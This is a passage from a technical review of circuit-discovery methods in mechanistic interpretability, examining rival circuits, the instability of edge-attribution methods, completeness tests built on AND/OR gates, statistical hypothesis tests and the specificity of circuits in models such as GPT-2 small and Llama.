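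The fidelity term penalises wrong answers, and the sparsity term penalises large circuits. The completeness term penalises a circuit if the rest of the model can still do the task without it. Chen and colleagues added the last term,

overlap = (1/|E|) Σ p(e), summed over the edges of earlier circuits

where |E| is the number of edges in the model. A new circuit can still reuse an edge, but only if the benefit outweighs the penalty.

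On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, this produced two circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on every prompt. They shared 96 edges, a Jaccard overlap of 4.1%, while two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46. Without the penalty, two runs from different random starting points overlapped by 18.5%. On several grammar tasks and Python documentation, pairs found with the penalty overlapped by 5–11% and had accuracies of 91–100%.

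Chen and colleagues then found twenty circuits for the indirect-object task, with and without the penalty:

| | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average circuit size | 987 edges | 929 edges |
| Average accuracy | 99.95% | 99.59% |
| Edges in all twenty circuits | 20 | 11 |
| Edges in at least one circuit | 6,560 | 7,382 |

They conclude that the circuits don't share a common core, and that a discovered circuit is one of many possible ways to implement the task.

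### A small shared core

The circuits have more in common than their low overlap suggests. As more circuits are compared, the set of edges common to all of them can only shrink and the set of edges in at least one can only grow, so the ratio between the two inevitably falls. If the twenty circuits were random, we would expect no edge to appear in all of them. Here 11 edges do, and Chen and colleagues report that an 11-edge intersection alone gets over 90% of the prompts right. The other 900 or so edges in each circuit add less than 10 percentage points. Two circuits can therefore overlap very little simply because they differ in edges that barely affect accuracy.

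Chen and colleagues searched the 11 edges for the smallest subset that still worked. They found a chain of three that runs from the token vectors to the first MLP block, then to the value input of head 7 in layer 10, and from that head to the output. It chooses the right name on 86.7% of prompts. Without these three edges, the larger circuits averaged 52.3%, close to guessing. When the researchers excluded these edges from the search, they found no circuit with an accuracy above 80%.

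Chen and colleagues argue that even these edges aren't indispensable. Removing any one of them from the otherwise intact model leaves accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowers it to about 31%. This drop is hard to explain. Once the head has lost its direct edge to the output, it can affect the answer only through the last two MLP blocks and the heads of the final layer, yet removing its value edge as well cuts accuracy from 99.8% to 31.6%. Someone should replicate this result before anyone relies on it.

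They also searched separately on prompts that name the giver first and prompts that name the receiver first. For each order, they found accurate circuits that used none of the three edges. But a circuit that only has to handle one order can get every prompt right by always choosing the name in the same position, so these circuits don't show that the model can do the full task without the core.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found a similar pattern but interpreted it differently. For its copying task, the researchers ran discovery three times on each of five Pythia models under each of five conditions, producing 75 circuits. The conditions differed in how common the prompts' tokens were in the training data. The circuits varied even between runs under the same condition, but the edges that most conditions shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the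 smallest. The paper concludes that discovery methods choose from many equivalent sets of edges, and that different edges are not enough to show different mechanisms.

### Does the model use these circuits?

Chen and colleagues say that their circuits are all active when the model runs normally, unlike the backup heads known since 2022. Their tests don't establish this, because they run the model with about 96% of its edges set to zero. Leaving the ordinary name movers out of a circuit turns them off, which activates the backup heads. A circuit built from backup heads could therefore be very accurate, and its score wouldn't distinguish it from a mechanism that is always active.

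The three-edge circuit is an example of a search building a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. Wang and colleagues identified its one attention head as a negative name mover, which lowers the logits of the names it attends to. In a normal run, the head attends mostly to "Mary", the right answer, and lowers its logit. In the three-edge circuit, the head receives nothing through its query and key inputs, so it should attend equally to every position. "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, so the head would lower the logit of "John" more and make "Mary" the likelier answer. If this explanation is right, the circuit solves the task by counting names.

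The pair of large circuits raises a similar doubt. When Chen and colleagues removed the first circuit from the model, accuracy fell to 46.2%, although the remaining edges included 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289. The second circuit works when everything else is set to zero, but it doesn't maintain the model's accuracy when only the first circuit is removed. It may depend on the few edges the two circuits share, or other components may interfere with it. The completeness term in the search also favors edges whose removal breaks the model.

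Researchers could get better evidence from the intact model by patching one circuit's edges with signals from a corrupted prompt, leaving the other edges unchanged, and comparing the effect with that of patching random sets of edges of the same size. They could also run the same search on a network with random weights. If the search found accurate circuits there too, finding them in GPT-2 small would be weak evidence of what that model had learned.

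The number of rival circuits also depends on how much of the model's output a circuit must reproduce. Chen and colleagues repeated their search with Edge Pruning, which patches in corrupted signals instead of zeros. When circuits only had to favour the right name, the two least similar circuits had an overlap of 0.064. When circuits had to match the model's whole output distribution, the minimum overlap rose to 0.34. Chen and colleagues suggest that the stricter objective keeps edges unrelated to the task. That may be part of the reason, but fewer circuits should also be able to pass a stricter test.

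None of this refutes Hanna and colleagues' expectation about complete circuits. If the model normally uses both low-overlap circuits, each one leaves out most of the other's edges, so neither is complete.

### The theoretical argument

Chen and colleagues also offer a proof that such circuits should exist. It has four steps:

1. Assume that each edge has a fixed effect on the logits, so that a circuit's effect is the sum of its edges' effects.
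2. Round these sums to a grid. If there are more possible circuits than grid cells, at least two circuits must fall into the same cell and have nearly identical logits.
3. If one cell contains enough circuits, two of them must have a low overlap, because only a limited number can overlap heavily with any given circuit.
4. If the full model prefers its answer by a margin γ, any circuit whose logits are all within γ/2 of the model's gives the same answer.

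The first assumption is plausible for small changes to the full model, but these circuits leave out about 96% of its edges. The problem with the second step is that two circuits in the same cell agree with each other but could both disagree with the model. Chen and colleagues assume that the circuits' logits are close to the model's, which is much of what they need to prove.

The counting condition is also hard to meet, because the number of grid cells multiplies with every logit on every prompt. For simplicity, the proof counts only one edge per attention head or MLP block, which gives GPT-2 small 156 edges and at most 2¹⁵⁶ circuits. With two logits per prompt and only two cells per logit, 78 prompts give 2¹⁵⁶ cells, so the argument no longer guarantees that any two circuits share a cell. Counting every edge separately would allow more prompts, but the grid would also need to be much finer.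 The case for many circuits therefore depends on the experiments.

### Rival explanations in very small networks

In a small enough network, researchers can test every possible circuit instead of relying on a search. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* to find out whether the usual criteria identify a unique explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They then ran each circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 computed XOR perfectly.

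Each circuit also had many possible interpretations. Méloux and colleagues interpreted a circuit by assigning each neuron a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that was consistent with the neuron's activity. They found an average of about 536 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that could represent each algorithm's intermediate values. To test a match, they changed a value in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network, and checked whether the outputs still agreed. They found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm.

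As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and every network had more than one. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These counts overstate the number of different mechanisms, because adding a connection that makes no difference to a working circuit gives another working circuit. XOR also has only four possible inputs, so it is an easy test to pass. Training the network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. A language model has to do a huge number of tasks with the same components, which may reduce the number of alternatives. Still, the experiment shows that more than one circuit can get a perfect score, and that even a single circuit can have several interpretations.

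Méloux and colleagues consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. Researchers who only want to predict or control a model's behaviour may not need a unique explanation, but those who want to know how the model works need stricter criteria. Choosing the smallest circuit isn't enough, since it could mean rejecting a completely different explanation for having one extra neuron.

### How much EAP-IG's circuits vary

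An ordinary discovery method can return different edges when the data change slightly, so researchers don't need a special search to get different circuits. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this for EAP-IG on three tasks, using GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They made 100 new datasets by drawing prompts from the original dataset with replacement, and ran the whole discovery procedure on each. They also tried freshly generated prompts and rephrased ones.

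Across models and tasks, the average overlap between two circuits was 0.561 for resampled data, 0.790 for new prompts and 0.799 for rephrased prompts. Here are the results for the indirect-object task, where the error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers:

| Model | Resampled: overlap / error | New prompts: overlap / error | Rephrased: overlap / error |
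|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.67 / 0.11 | 0.88 / 0.03 | 0.89 / 0.01 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 / 0.66 | 0.86 / 0.15 | 0.88 / 0.16 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 / 0.69 | 0.76 / 0.22 | 0.74 / 0.18 |

It is surprising that resampling the same prompts changes the circuits more than generating new ones. The errors for the Llama models also differ so much between columns that the circuits may not be comparable. (The high overlap for rephrased prompts doesn't rule out template dependence, since a few rephrasings may all use the same circuit.)

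Many of the circuits were also tiny, and overlap is hard to interpret without the circuits' size and score. With the default settings, Llama-3.2-1B's indirect-object circuit has seven edges and disagrees with the model on 65% of prompts. If two seven-edge circuits differ by a single edge, their overlap drops to 0.75. GPT-2 small's circuit for subject-verb agreement has only one edge, and it was the same edge every time, so the overlap is 1.00.

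Méloux and colleagues trace the instability to edge scores that vary between prompts. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's true patching effect was often about half its mean. With EAP's estimates, it was often larger than the mean. This variation alone shouldn't make the averages very uncertain, because even if the standard deviation equals the mean, an average over 1,000 prompts has a standard error of about 3% of the mean. The circuit probably changes because many edges have similar averages near the cut-off, so small differences determine which ones are included.

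The choice of settings had an even larger effect. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, some circuits for the same task had overlaps of only 0.07 to 0.09 with the median circuit, which Méloux and colleagues used as a reference. In the base model, one setting gave a 448-edge circuit that must contain the entire seven-edge median circuit, because their overlap of 0.016 is the highest these sizes allow (7/448).

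### A more stable edge score

Part of this variation comes from how the method scores edges, and Wu and colleagues designed CEAP to reduce it. Suppose a signal a moves from its corrupted value a₀ to its clean value a_K in K steps, and g_k is the gradient of the output measure at step k. The two methods score the signal as follows:

EAP-IG: (a_K − a₀) · (1/K) Σ g_k

CEAP: Σ g_k · (a_(k+1) − a_k)

The CEAP sum is known as conductance. The two scores agree if the signal moves at a constant rate, but in a network it often doesn't.

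For example, two signals might both move from 0 to 1 in two steps. The first moves by 0.9 and then 0.1, with gradients of 1 and 9, so it changes the output by 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8. The second moves by 0.5 each time, with a gradient of 3 throughout, so it changes the output by 3. CEAP gives the signals these same scores. EAP-IG scores the first 5 and the second 3, so it wrongly ranks the first signal higher.

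Wu and colleagues prove that when the output is a sum of separate branches, conductance always ranks the branches by how much patching each one changes the output. EAP-IG's score may rank them differently. The proof doesn't cover a whole transformer, where one edge's signal also affects later components.

The stability test compared circuits found from four samples of 1,000 prompts, drawn from a pool of about 10,000. It covered three tasks and four models, up to Pythia-2.8B, and kept different templates separate. CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as EAP-IG's and were about equally faithful. Both methods used 200 steps, so CEAP's advantage in overlap doesn't come from a finer approximation.

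CEAP makes two researchers with different samples more likely to report the same circuit. Other circuits may still score as well, and a stable method can miss them every time it is run.

### Repeating discovery in practice

Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely resample their data and report how much the circuits and their errors vary. Combined with the other results, this suggests the following procedure:

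1. Set aside test prompts. Resample the rest with replacement, ideally 100 times, and repeat the whole discovery procedure at a fixed circuit size.
2. Score every circuit on the same test prompts, and report the average and the range.
3. Report the average overlap between pairs of circuits, next to the overlap expected by chance. If each circuit keeps a share p of the model's edges, this is about p/(2 − p), or 0.5% for circuits with 1% of the edges.
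4. Score the edges that most runs selected as a circuit of their own.
5. Repeat discovery with another method, other random starting points or a penalty on reused edges, and score any rival circuits in the same way.

Researchers should read the overlap and the scores together:

| Overlap between runs | Faithfulness scores | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | Good | Discovery is stable, but a different search may still find rivals |
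| Low | Good | The circuits share a small core, or the model has interchangeable routes |
| High | Poor | The method keeps finding the same inadequate circuit |
| Low | Poor | The edge scores are too noisy, or the circuits are too small |

In the second case, the score of the shared edges helps decide between the two explanations. If the shared edges score nearly as well as the full circuits, the circuits differ mostly in edges that matter little. If they score badly, the circuits may depend on different routes, and the next step is to patch each route in the intact model. Faithfulness often misranks circuits with close scores, so a slightly higher score is not a good reason to prefer one circuit over another.

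*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends keeping the edges that most runs select, as in step 4. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* does something similar with whole components, finding a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts and keeping the components that appear in at least a chosen share of those circuits. Both approaches filter out accidental choices, but they can also discard essential edges or components. If two edges do the same job and each run selects one of them at random, each will appear in about half the runs, and a stricter threshold will remove both.

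## Testing completeness, necessity and specificity

A faithfulness score tests only whether a circuit is sufficient for the behaviour. It can't detect a second route to the answer outside the circuit, or show whether the circuit's components matter just as much for every other task. A good average score can also include prompts on which the circuit fails badly. To check for these problems, researchers remove the circuit instead of isolating it, compare it with random circuits, and look for the prompts on which it does worst.

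### Removing the same parts from circuit and model

Wang and colleagues call a circuit complete if it keeps behaving like the model when both lose the same parts. For any set K of components in the circuit C, they compute

incompleteness(K) = |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

where M is the full model, F is the average logit difference, and C∖K is the circuit with K removed. A complete circuit has a low value for every possible K. If K is empty, the formula just compares the circuit with the intact model, so a faithfulness test is only one of the many comparisons that completeness requires.

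Suppose a model has two identical paths to the answer. Either path alone gives a logit difference of 4, both together also give 4, and the model without them gives 0:

| Circuit | Removed (K) | Circuit without K | Model without K | Incompleteness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path 1 | Nothing | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Path 1 | Path 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Both paths | Nothing | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Both paths | Path 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
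| Both paths | Both paths | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The circuit with only path 1 is perfectly faithful, and a search for the smallest faithful circuit would select it over a circuit with both paths. The smaller circuit's incompleteness appears only when path 1 is removed from the model and path 2 still produces the answer.

The full test takes a lot of compute because the number of sets doubles with every added component. The indirect-object circuit found by hand has 26 heads and therefore about 67 million possible sets, each of which requires running both the circuit and the model over the dataset. The full test is impossible for a circuit of a few hundred edges.

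Wang and colleagues tested ten random sets of heads, each class of heads (such as all the name movers), and ten sets from a greedy search that picked heads one at a time to maximize incompleteness. Incompleteness was low for the random sets and the classes, but reached as high as 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference, for the greedy sets. (The circuit's faithfulness is also 87%, by coincidence.) The greedy sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers couldn't interpret them.

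The smaller circuit without backup and negative heads shows why the checks that need less compute are still useful. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit, so it was the more faithful of the two. But removing random sets or whole classes of heads revealed that it was incomplete, because the model then did much better than the circuit. The greedy search found similarly large gaps for both circuits.

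A circuit can have a high value even if it includes everything the model normally uses. For example, a circuit without the backup name movers may describe a normal run quite well and still fail this test. Leaving them out matters more to someone who wants to disable the behaviour.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) trace much of this incompleteness to how standard methods test edges. They describe a component and its incoming edges as one of three logic gates. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs only one, and an ADDER gate sums them. The two redundant paths above form an OR gate.

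Most discovery methods use noising, which corrupts edges in a clean run. Denoising restores clean signals in a corrupted run. Here is what happens to a gate with two inputs if a clean signal is worth 1 and a corrupted one is worth 0:

| Gate | Clean run | Clean run, one input corrupted | Corrupted run | Corrupted run, one input restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
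| ADDER | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Noising one input changes the output of an AND or ADDER gate but not of an OR gate, so noising misses edges into OR gates. Denoising one input misses edges into AND gates instead, but it does change the output of an OR or ADDER gate.

How much a noising method misses depends on how it searches. EAP scores each edge with the others in place, so it gives both inputs of an OR gate a low score and can miss the gate completely. ACDC removes the first input it tests, because the output doesn't change, and then has to keep the other, so the order of testing determines which one it keeps. Edge Pruning also tends to keep one input, and which one depends on the random starting values of the mask. This is one way repeated runs can return different circuits with equally good scores.

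Chen, Yang and colleagues recover the missing edges by running each discovery method with both interventions. They also use the two results to sort the edges:

- An edge that only noising finds belongs to an AND gate.
- An edge that only denoising finds belongs to an OR gate.
- An edge that both find belongs to an ADDER gate.

Sorting edges works only if the noising and denoising circuits are about the same size. If the noising circuit is much larger, it will include some ADDER edges that the smaller denoising circuit left out, and the method will mislabel them as AND edges.

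The experiments used GPT-2 small and circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges, on tasks involving indirect objects, Greater-Than and reflexive pronouns ("Many girls insulted themselves"). At equal size, removing a circuit found with both noising and denoising reduced the model's performance more than removing one found with noising alone. The difference was largest for EAP. Circuits found with both interventions were about as faithful as those found with noising alone, while those found with denoising alone were less faithful.

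The combined circuits also varied less between random seeds. For indirect-object circuits of 1,000 edges, adding denoising reduced the average number of edges that differed between two circuits by 5 for EAP, 22 for ACDC and about 90 for Edge Pruning.

The completeness result is not fully independent evidence, because the combined method is partly optimised for the test. Chen, Yang and colleagues measure completeness by removing the whole circuit and checking whether the model fails, which is Wang and colleagues' test with K equal to C. The combined method's denoising objective selects a circuit such that the output matches the corrupted run when the circuit's edges carry corrupted signals and all other edges carry clean ones. That is the same as removing the circuit from a clean run. Testing many different sets K would be a more independent check.

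A circuit can also pass the removal test for the wrong reasons if researchers only remove the whole circuit at once. An AND gate fails if it loses any input, so removing a circuit with one input from each AND gate can do as much damage as removing a circuit with all of them. When Wang and colleagues removed MLP blocks one at a time, only removing the first did serious harm. A circuit consisting of just that block might look fairly complete by this measure, although it explains almost nothing about how the model chooses between the names. Researchers therefore need to report the removal test together with faithfulness.

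The gates are a simplification, because real signals are vectors and a component can be partly redundant. But in the indirect-object circuit that ACDC recovered, OR gates almost always received edges from heads with the same known function, while AND gates typically combined heads with different functions. This pattern is expected if OR gates connect backups and AND gates connect successive or complementary steps.

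### Hypothesis tests and random circuits

Removing any large part of a model does some damage, so a removal test needs a baseline. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, by Shi and colleagues, turns the usual claims about circuits into statistical tests and applies them to six published circuits. Two belong to models compiled from short programs, so the correct circuit is known. The other four come from trained models: the indirect-object and Greater-Than circuits in GPT-2 small, a Python documentation circuit in a four-layer model, and an induction circuit, which continues repeated text, in a two-layer model.

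Three of the tests take an ideal circuit as the null hypothesis, so a circuit fails if the data reject it:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the model are equally likely to do better on a given prompt. If Δ is the circuit's task performance minus the model's, the null hypothesis is |P(Δ > 0) − ½| < 0.1.
- Independence: once the circuit is removed, the model's performance on each prompt is statistically independent of the intact model's performance.
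- Minimality: every edge in the circuit matters. The researchers add random paths to the circuit and measure the effect of removing an added edge. The null hypothesis is that removing a given original edge has a larger effect in more than 90% of comparisons.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
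| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Unclear |

(The paper's main results list the Python documentation circuit as minimal, but its appendix lists it as failing and reports that fewer than half of its edges mattered significantly more than random ones.)

None of the four circuits from trained models passed the equivalence test. The indirect-object circuit did better than the model on 24% of prompts, and the others did better on 3–10%. The test depends only on which of the two does better on each prompt, not by how much. A circuit that scores 0.01 logits below the model on every prompt fails, while one that scores 3 logits above it on half the prompts and 3 below it on the rest passes.

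The independence test has a similar gap. If the model without the circuit still did the task equally well on every prompt, its performance would be constant and therefore independent of any other variable, so the circuit would pass. A circuit can also pass because there is too little data to detect a relationship, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how often their tests miss a real failure.

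The minimality results are easier to use. By removing the least important edges first, the researchers could delete about half of the Greater-Than circuit and about 20% of the indirect-object circuit with little effect on faithfulness.

Two more flexible tests compare a circuit with random ones, which the researchers build by adding random paths from input to output until they reach a chosen size. Here the null hypothesis is that the circuit is nothing special, so a circuit passes if the data reject it. For sufficiency it is

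P( error(C) < error(R) ) < 0.9

where R is a random circuit and the error is the average squared difference from the model's task performance. With 100 random circuits and a 5% significance level, the circuit has to beat at least 96 of them.

Comparing a circuit with random circuits of the same size tests whether it is better than a chance selection, and using larger random circuits makes the test harder. The indirect-object and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. The other two circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 30% of the edges.

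A random circuit with 90% of the edges is easy to beat because it very often lacks one that the behaviour needs. If a behaviour needs 44 particular edges and a random circuit includes each with a probability of 0.9, the circuit will contain all 44 only about 1% of the time. Random circuits are a useful minimum standard, but they don't help much in choosing between two good circuits.

To test necessity, Shi and colleagues compared removing each circuit with removing a random one of the same size. Removing any of the four circuits did significantly more damage than removing random circuits drawn from the rest of the model. When the random circuits could come from anywhere in the model, the Python documentation circuit no longer passed the test.

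On the indirect-object and Greater-Than tasks, removing the circuit took the model further from its normal performance than removing every edge did. This happened when the removed signals were replaced with signals from corrupted prompts, but not when they were replaced with zeros. This may be because the parts left after removing the circuit push the output towards the wrong answer, whereas the output of a fully corrupted model doesn't strongly favour either answer. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge it, especially when the replacement signals come from corrupted prompts.

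### Worst-case inputs

All these tests average over prompts. To find out how badly a circuit can fail on an ordinary prompt from its own task, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, measured the KL divergence between circuit and model on a million pairs of clean and corrupted prompts for each of three published circuits. They did this once with any clean prompt paired with any corrupted one, and once with the pairs matched as in the original studies, so that in an indirect-object pair, for example, only the names differed:

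| Circuit | Any pair: mean | Any pair: 99th percentile | Any pair: maximum | Matched: mean | Matched: 99th percentile | Matched: maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Python documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-Than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

They prefer unrestricted pairs because the algorithm that Wang and colleagues describe doesn't depend on the place or the object. That reading is fair, but signals from a different sentence can also distort the model's output, and the indirect-object circuit's mean divergence was almost nine times higher with unrestricted pairs. The matched results are more relevant for judging the circuit as its discoverers tested it.

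The indirect-object circuit fails seriously even in matched cases. Its worst KL divergence is 15 times the mean, and a small denominator can't be the cause because KL divergence isn't a ratio. When Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house and Jacob gives away a necklace, the model names Stephen as the receiver, but the circuit confidently names Jacob. The Greater-Than circuit is much more robust. In its ten worst matched cases, the circuit's and the model's most likely answers were all valid years.

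Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso noticed that, with unrestricted pairs, the indirect-object circuit did especially badly on romantic objects. They speculate that components outside the circuit become active when such an object appears. Six of the ten worst pairs involved a kiss or a necklace, but four of those six used the same sentence about Erica and Justin. The other four pairs involved a basketball. A breakdown by object also showed high divergences for kisses and necklaces, though the circuit did poorly on some other objects too. The dataset has only eight objects, so the pattern is worth following up but not yet well established.

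The largest divergence in a sample doesn't limit what could happen on new prompts, but a high percentile can. To get an upper bound on the p-th percentile x(p), with p written as a fraction, one sorts n independent results and takes the one at rank ⌈(p + ε)n⌉, where ε is a small safety margin. The probability that this value is at least x(p) is

P( B ≤ ⌈(p + ε)n⌉ − 1 )

where B is a binomial variable with n trials and success probability p. For the 99th percentile, a margin of 0.005 and 95% confidence, this takes 1,049 prompts, and the bound is the sixth-largest divergence among them. It applies only to prompts drawn in the same way as the sample.

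### Consistency and specificity

A circuit can pass these tests without being specific to its task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, by Li and Subramani, examines both specificity and consistency, which is how much the same parts matter across different prompts for one task. They tested five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, on six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, identifying indirect objects, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and the easy and challenging versions of a school science test.

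The researchers divided the models in two ways. Component-level circuits consist of attention heads and MLP blocks, with 234 to 1,188 of these units per model. Neuron-level circuits consist of individual MLP neurons, with 229,376 to 350,208 per model. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they selected the 10% of units with the highest attribution scores. The task's circuit contained every unit selected on at least half the prompts.

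They repeated everything with two attribution methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP). RelP replaces the ordinary gradient with a signal that follows rules designed to preserve the total attribution from one layer to the next.

For necessity, they compared removing the circuit with removing a control, a random set from outside the circuit with the same number of heads and MLP blocks (or neurons):

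necessity = (accuracy without control − accuracy without circuit) / accuracy of intact model

If a model gets 90% of prompts right, 80% with the control removed and 30% with the circuit removed, the circuit's necessity is (0.8 − 0.3)/0.9, or about 0.56. The control is needed because removing any set the size of the circuit reduces the model's capacity.

For specificity, they compared the damage from a task's own circuit with the damage from the other five:

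specificity gap = drop on A without A's circuit − average drop on A without another task's circuit

A gap of zero means that removing A's own circuit is no worse for A than removing another task's circuit. The main results use zero ablation:

| Measure | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median share of a prompt's circuit found in the task's circuit | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
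| Average necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Specificity gap, zero ablation (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |
| Specificity gap, mean ablation (points) | 1.6 | 6.9 | 36.1 | 30.7 |

Component-level circuits are therefore consistent across prompts but barely specific, while neuron-level circuits are specific but share few neurons between prompts. The RelP gap averaged 5.4 points, but it was about 13 points in the two Gemma models and between −1.0 and 1.1 points in the other three.

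The low consistency of neuron-level circuits may be partly due to differences in the prompts' content. Li and Subramani repeated the tests in Gemma 2 2B with features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to split a model's internal signals into many features, with only a few active at once. Feature circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent. On the indirect-object task, removing the 256 features shared by at least half the prompts left accuracy at 100%, but removing each prompt's own top features made the right name far less likely. They conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between prompts. A model can therefore use the same algorithm on different prompts even if the circuits have few features or neurons in common.

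### Why component-level circuits overlap

The results also depend heavily on the attribution method. Judged by overlap alone, changing the method changed the circuit more than changing the task did. The EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.23 at the component level, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

This is partly because EAP-IG strongly favours MLP blocks, which make up 93.5% and 98.5% of its circuits in the two Gemma models. Gemma 2 2B has only 26 MLP blocks, and its EAP-IG circuit for addition includes about 24 of them. Any two sets of 24 blocks out of 26 must share at least 22, so their overlap is at least about 0.85. The high overlap between tasks in these models is therefore largely due to the small number of MLP blocks available. In the Llama and Qwen models, components common to two tasks made up a lower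 share, 45–49%, of all the components in either circuit.

The same numbers limit the matched controls. With 24 of the 26 MLP blocks in the circuit, the two left outside are too few to build a control with the same mix of heads and MLP blocks. Such a circuit may therefore appear necessary partly because removing MLP blocks does more damage than removing attention heads. Neuron-level circuits don't have this problem, because they leave plenty of neurons from which to build a control.

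Necessity also varied by task. It was low for Boolean logic at both levels, but four of the five models got only 57–72% of those two-choice questions right to begin with, so they had little accuracy to lose. Necessity was also low for indirect objects at the neuron level. A low value doesn't prove that the model makes no use of the circuit, because it can also come from redundancy, as when removing one input of an OR gate does no harm.

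### Does low specificity refute a circuit?

Whether low specificity counts against a circuit depends on what the researchers claim. A sufficient circuit has to include everything the behaviour needs, even steps that almost any behaviour needs, such as the early processing of tokens. Removing a correct circuit for addition can therefore harm the model's ability to identify indirect objects as much as its ability to add. Low specificity does refute the stronger claims that the circuit is a mechanism for addition in particular, or that removing it would affect only addition.

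Li and Subramani found some evidence that the shared components do general work. In Llama 3.2 3B, all six EAP-IG circuits shared 17 components, of which 14 were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. One head gave 7.9 times as much attention to the marker at the start of the text as to the prompt itself, a common pattern in heads with nothing relevant to copy. The other two attended to the tokens that mattered for each task. The researchers call this evidence preliminary, and they didn't analyse the MLP blocks, which make up most of the shared set.

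They also split each pair of circuits into shared components and components exclusive to one circuit. Removing the shared components did the most damage on every task except addition. For most tasks, removing the exclusive components hurt other tasks at least as much as the circuit's own task, which suggests that many of these components are noise from the attribution method. The components exclusive to the addition circuit, however, accounted for 95% of the model's accuracy on addition but only 25% on the other tasks.

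The addition result shows that a circuit can contain task-specific components even when its specificity gap is near zero. If two circuits share components that every task needs, removing either circuit brings accuracy close to its minimum, so the loss of the task-specific components can barely lower it further. Researchers should therefore also compute the gap for the exclusive components alone, as Li and Subramani did.

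Removing whole components can also hide differences between tasks. Two tasks may rely on different neurons in the same MLP block, as the four arithmetic operations do in Llama3-8B, and removing the whole block hurts performance on both. Two tasks may also use the same heads but connect them differently. Circuits made of edges can distinguish such tasks. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the addition circuit did worse than the empty circuit on entity binding. That result comes from running a circuit on another task instead of removing it, so it doesn't contradict the small specificity gaps.

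The specificity gap for EAP-IG's component-level circuits was also small under mean ablation, so the low specificity isn't just a result of zero ablation. A more informative experiment would remove individual edges by patching in signals from a corrupted prompt that changes only the information the task depends on, then measure the damage to that task, to the other five and to ordinary text. If removing the shared edges damaged everything and removing the rest damaged only their own task, the circuit would contain a task-specific mechanism as well as edges the model uses more generally. If removing any subset of edges harmed the other tasks at least as much as its own, that would seriously undermine the claim to have found a task-specific mechanism.

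## Judging what a faithfulness score supports

Papers that report a faithful circuit often make four claims at once, and each claim needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Sufficiency: these edges are enough to produce the model's output under a stated ablation | A faithfulness score on held-out prompts |
| Use: the model relies on these edges in ordinary runs | Interventions that change the circuit's signals in the otherwise intact model |
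| Unity: the edges form one mechanism | Transfer between groups of prompts, and checks for mechanisms that operate side by side |
| Interpretation: the human account of what the parts compute is right | Interventions whose results the account predicts in advance |

A faithfulness score is direct evidence only about whether a circuit is sufficient. It doesn't measure whether the circuit's internal signals match those of a normal run, and it doesn't depend on any description of what the components do. If Wang and colleagues had swapped the labels "name mover" and "duplicate-token head" in their indirect-object circuit, the score would still have been 87%.

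*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows how intervening on the whole network can distinguish a circuit that is sufficient to reproduce the output from the circuit the network uses. In its example, two units, A and B, each copy an input of 0 or 1 and feed an OR gate. If ablation sets a unit to 0, A alone, B alone, and both together all reproduce the output perfectly. But when the input is 0, setting A to 1 makes the network output 1, while the circuit with only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, so only the circuit with both units remains.

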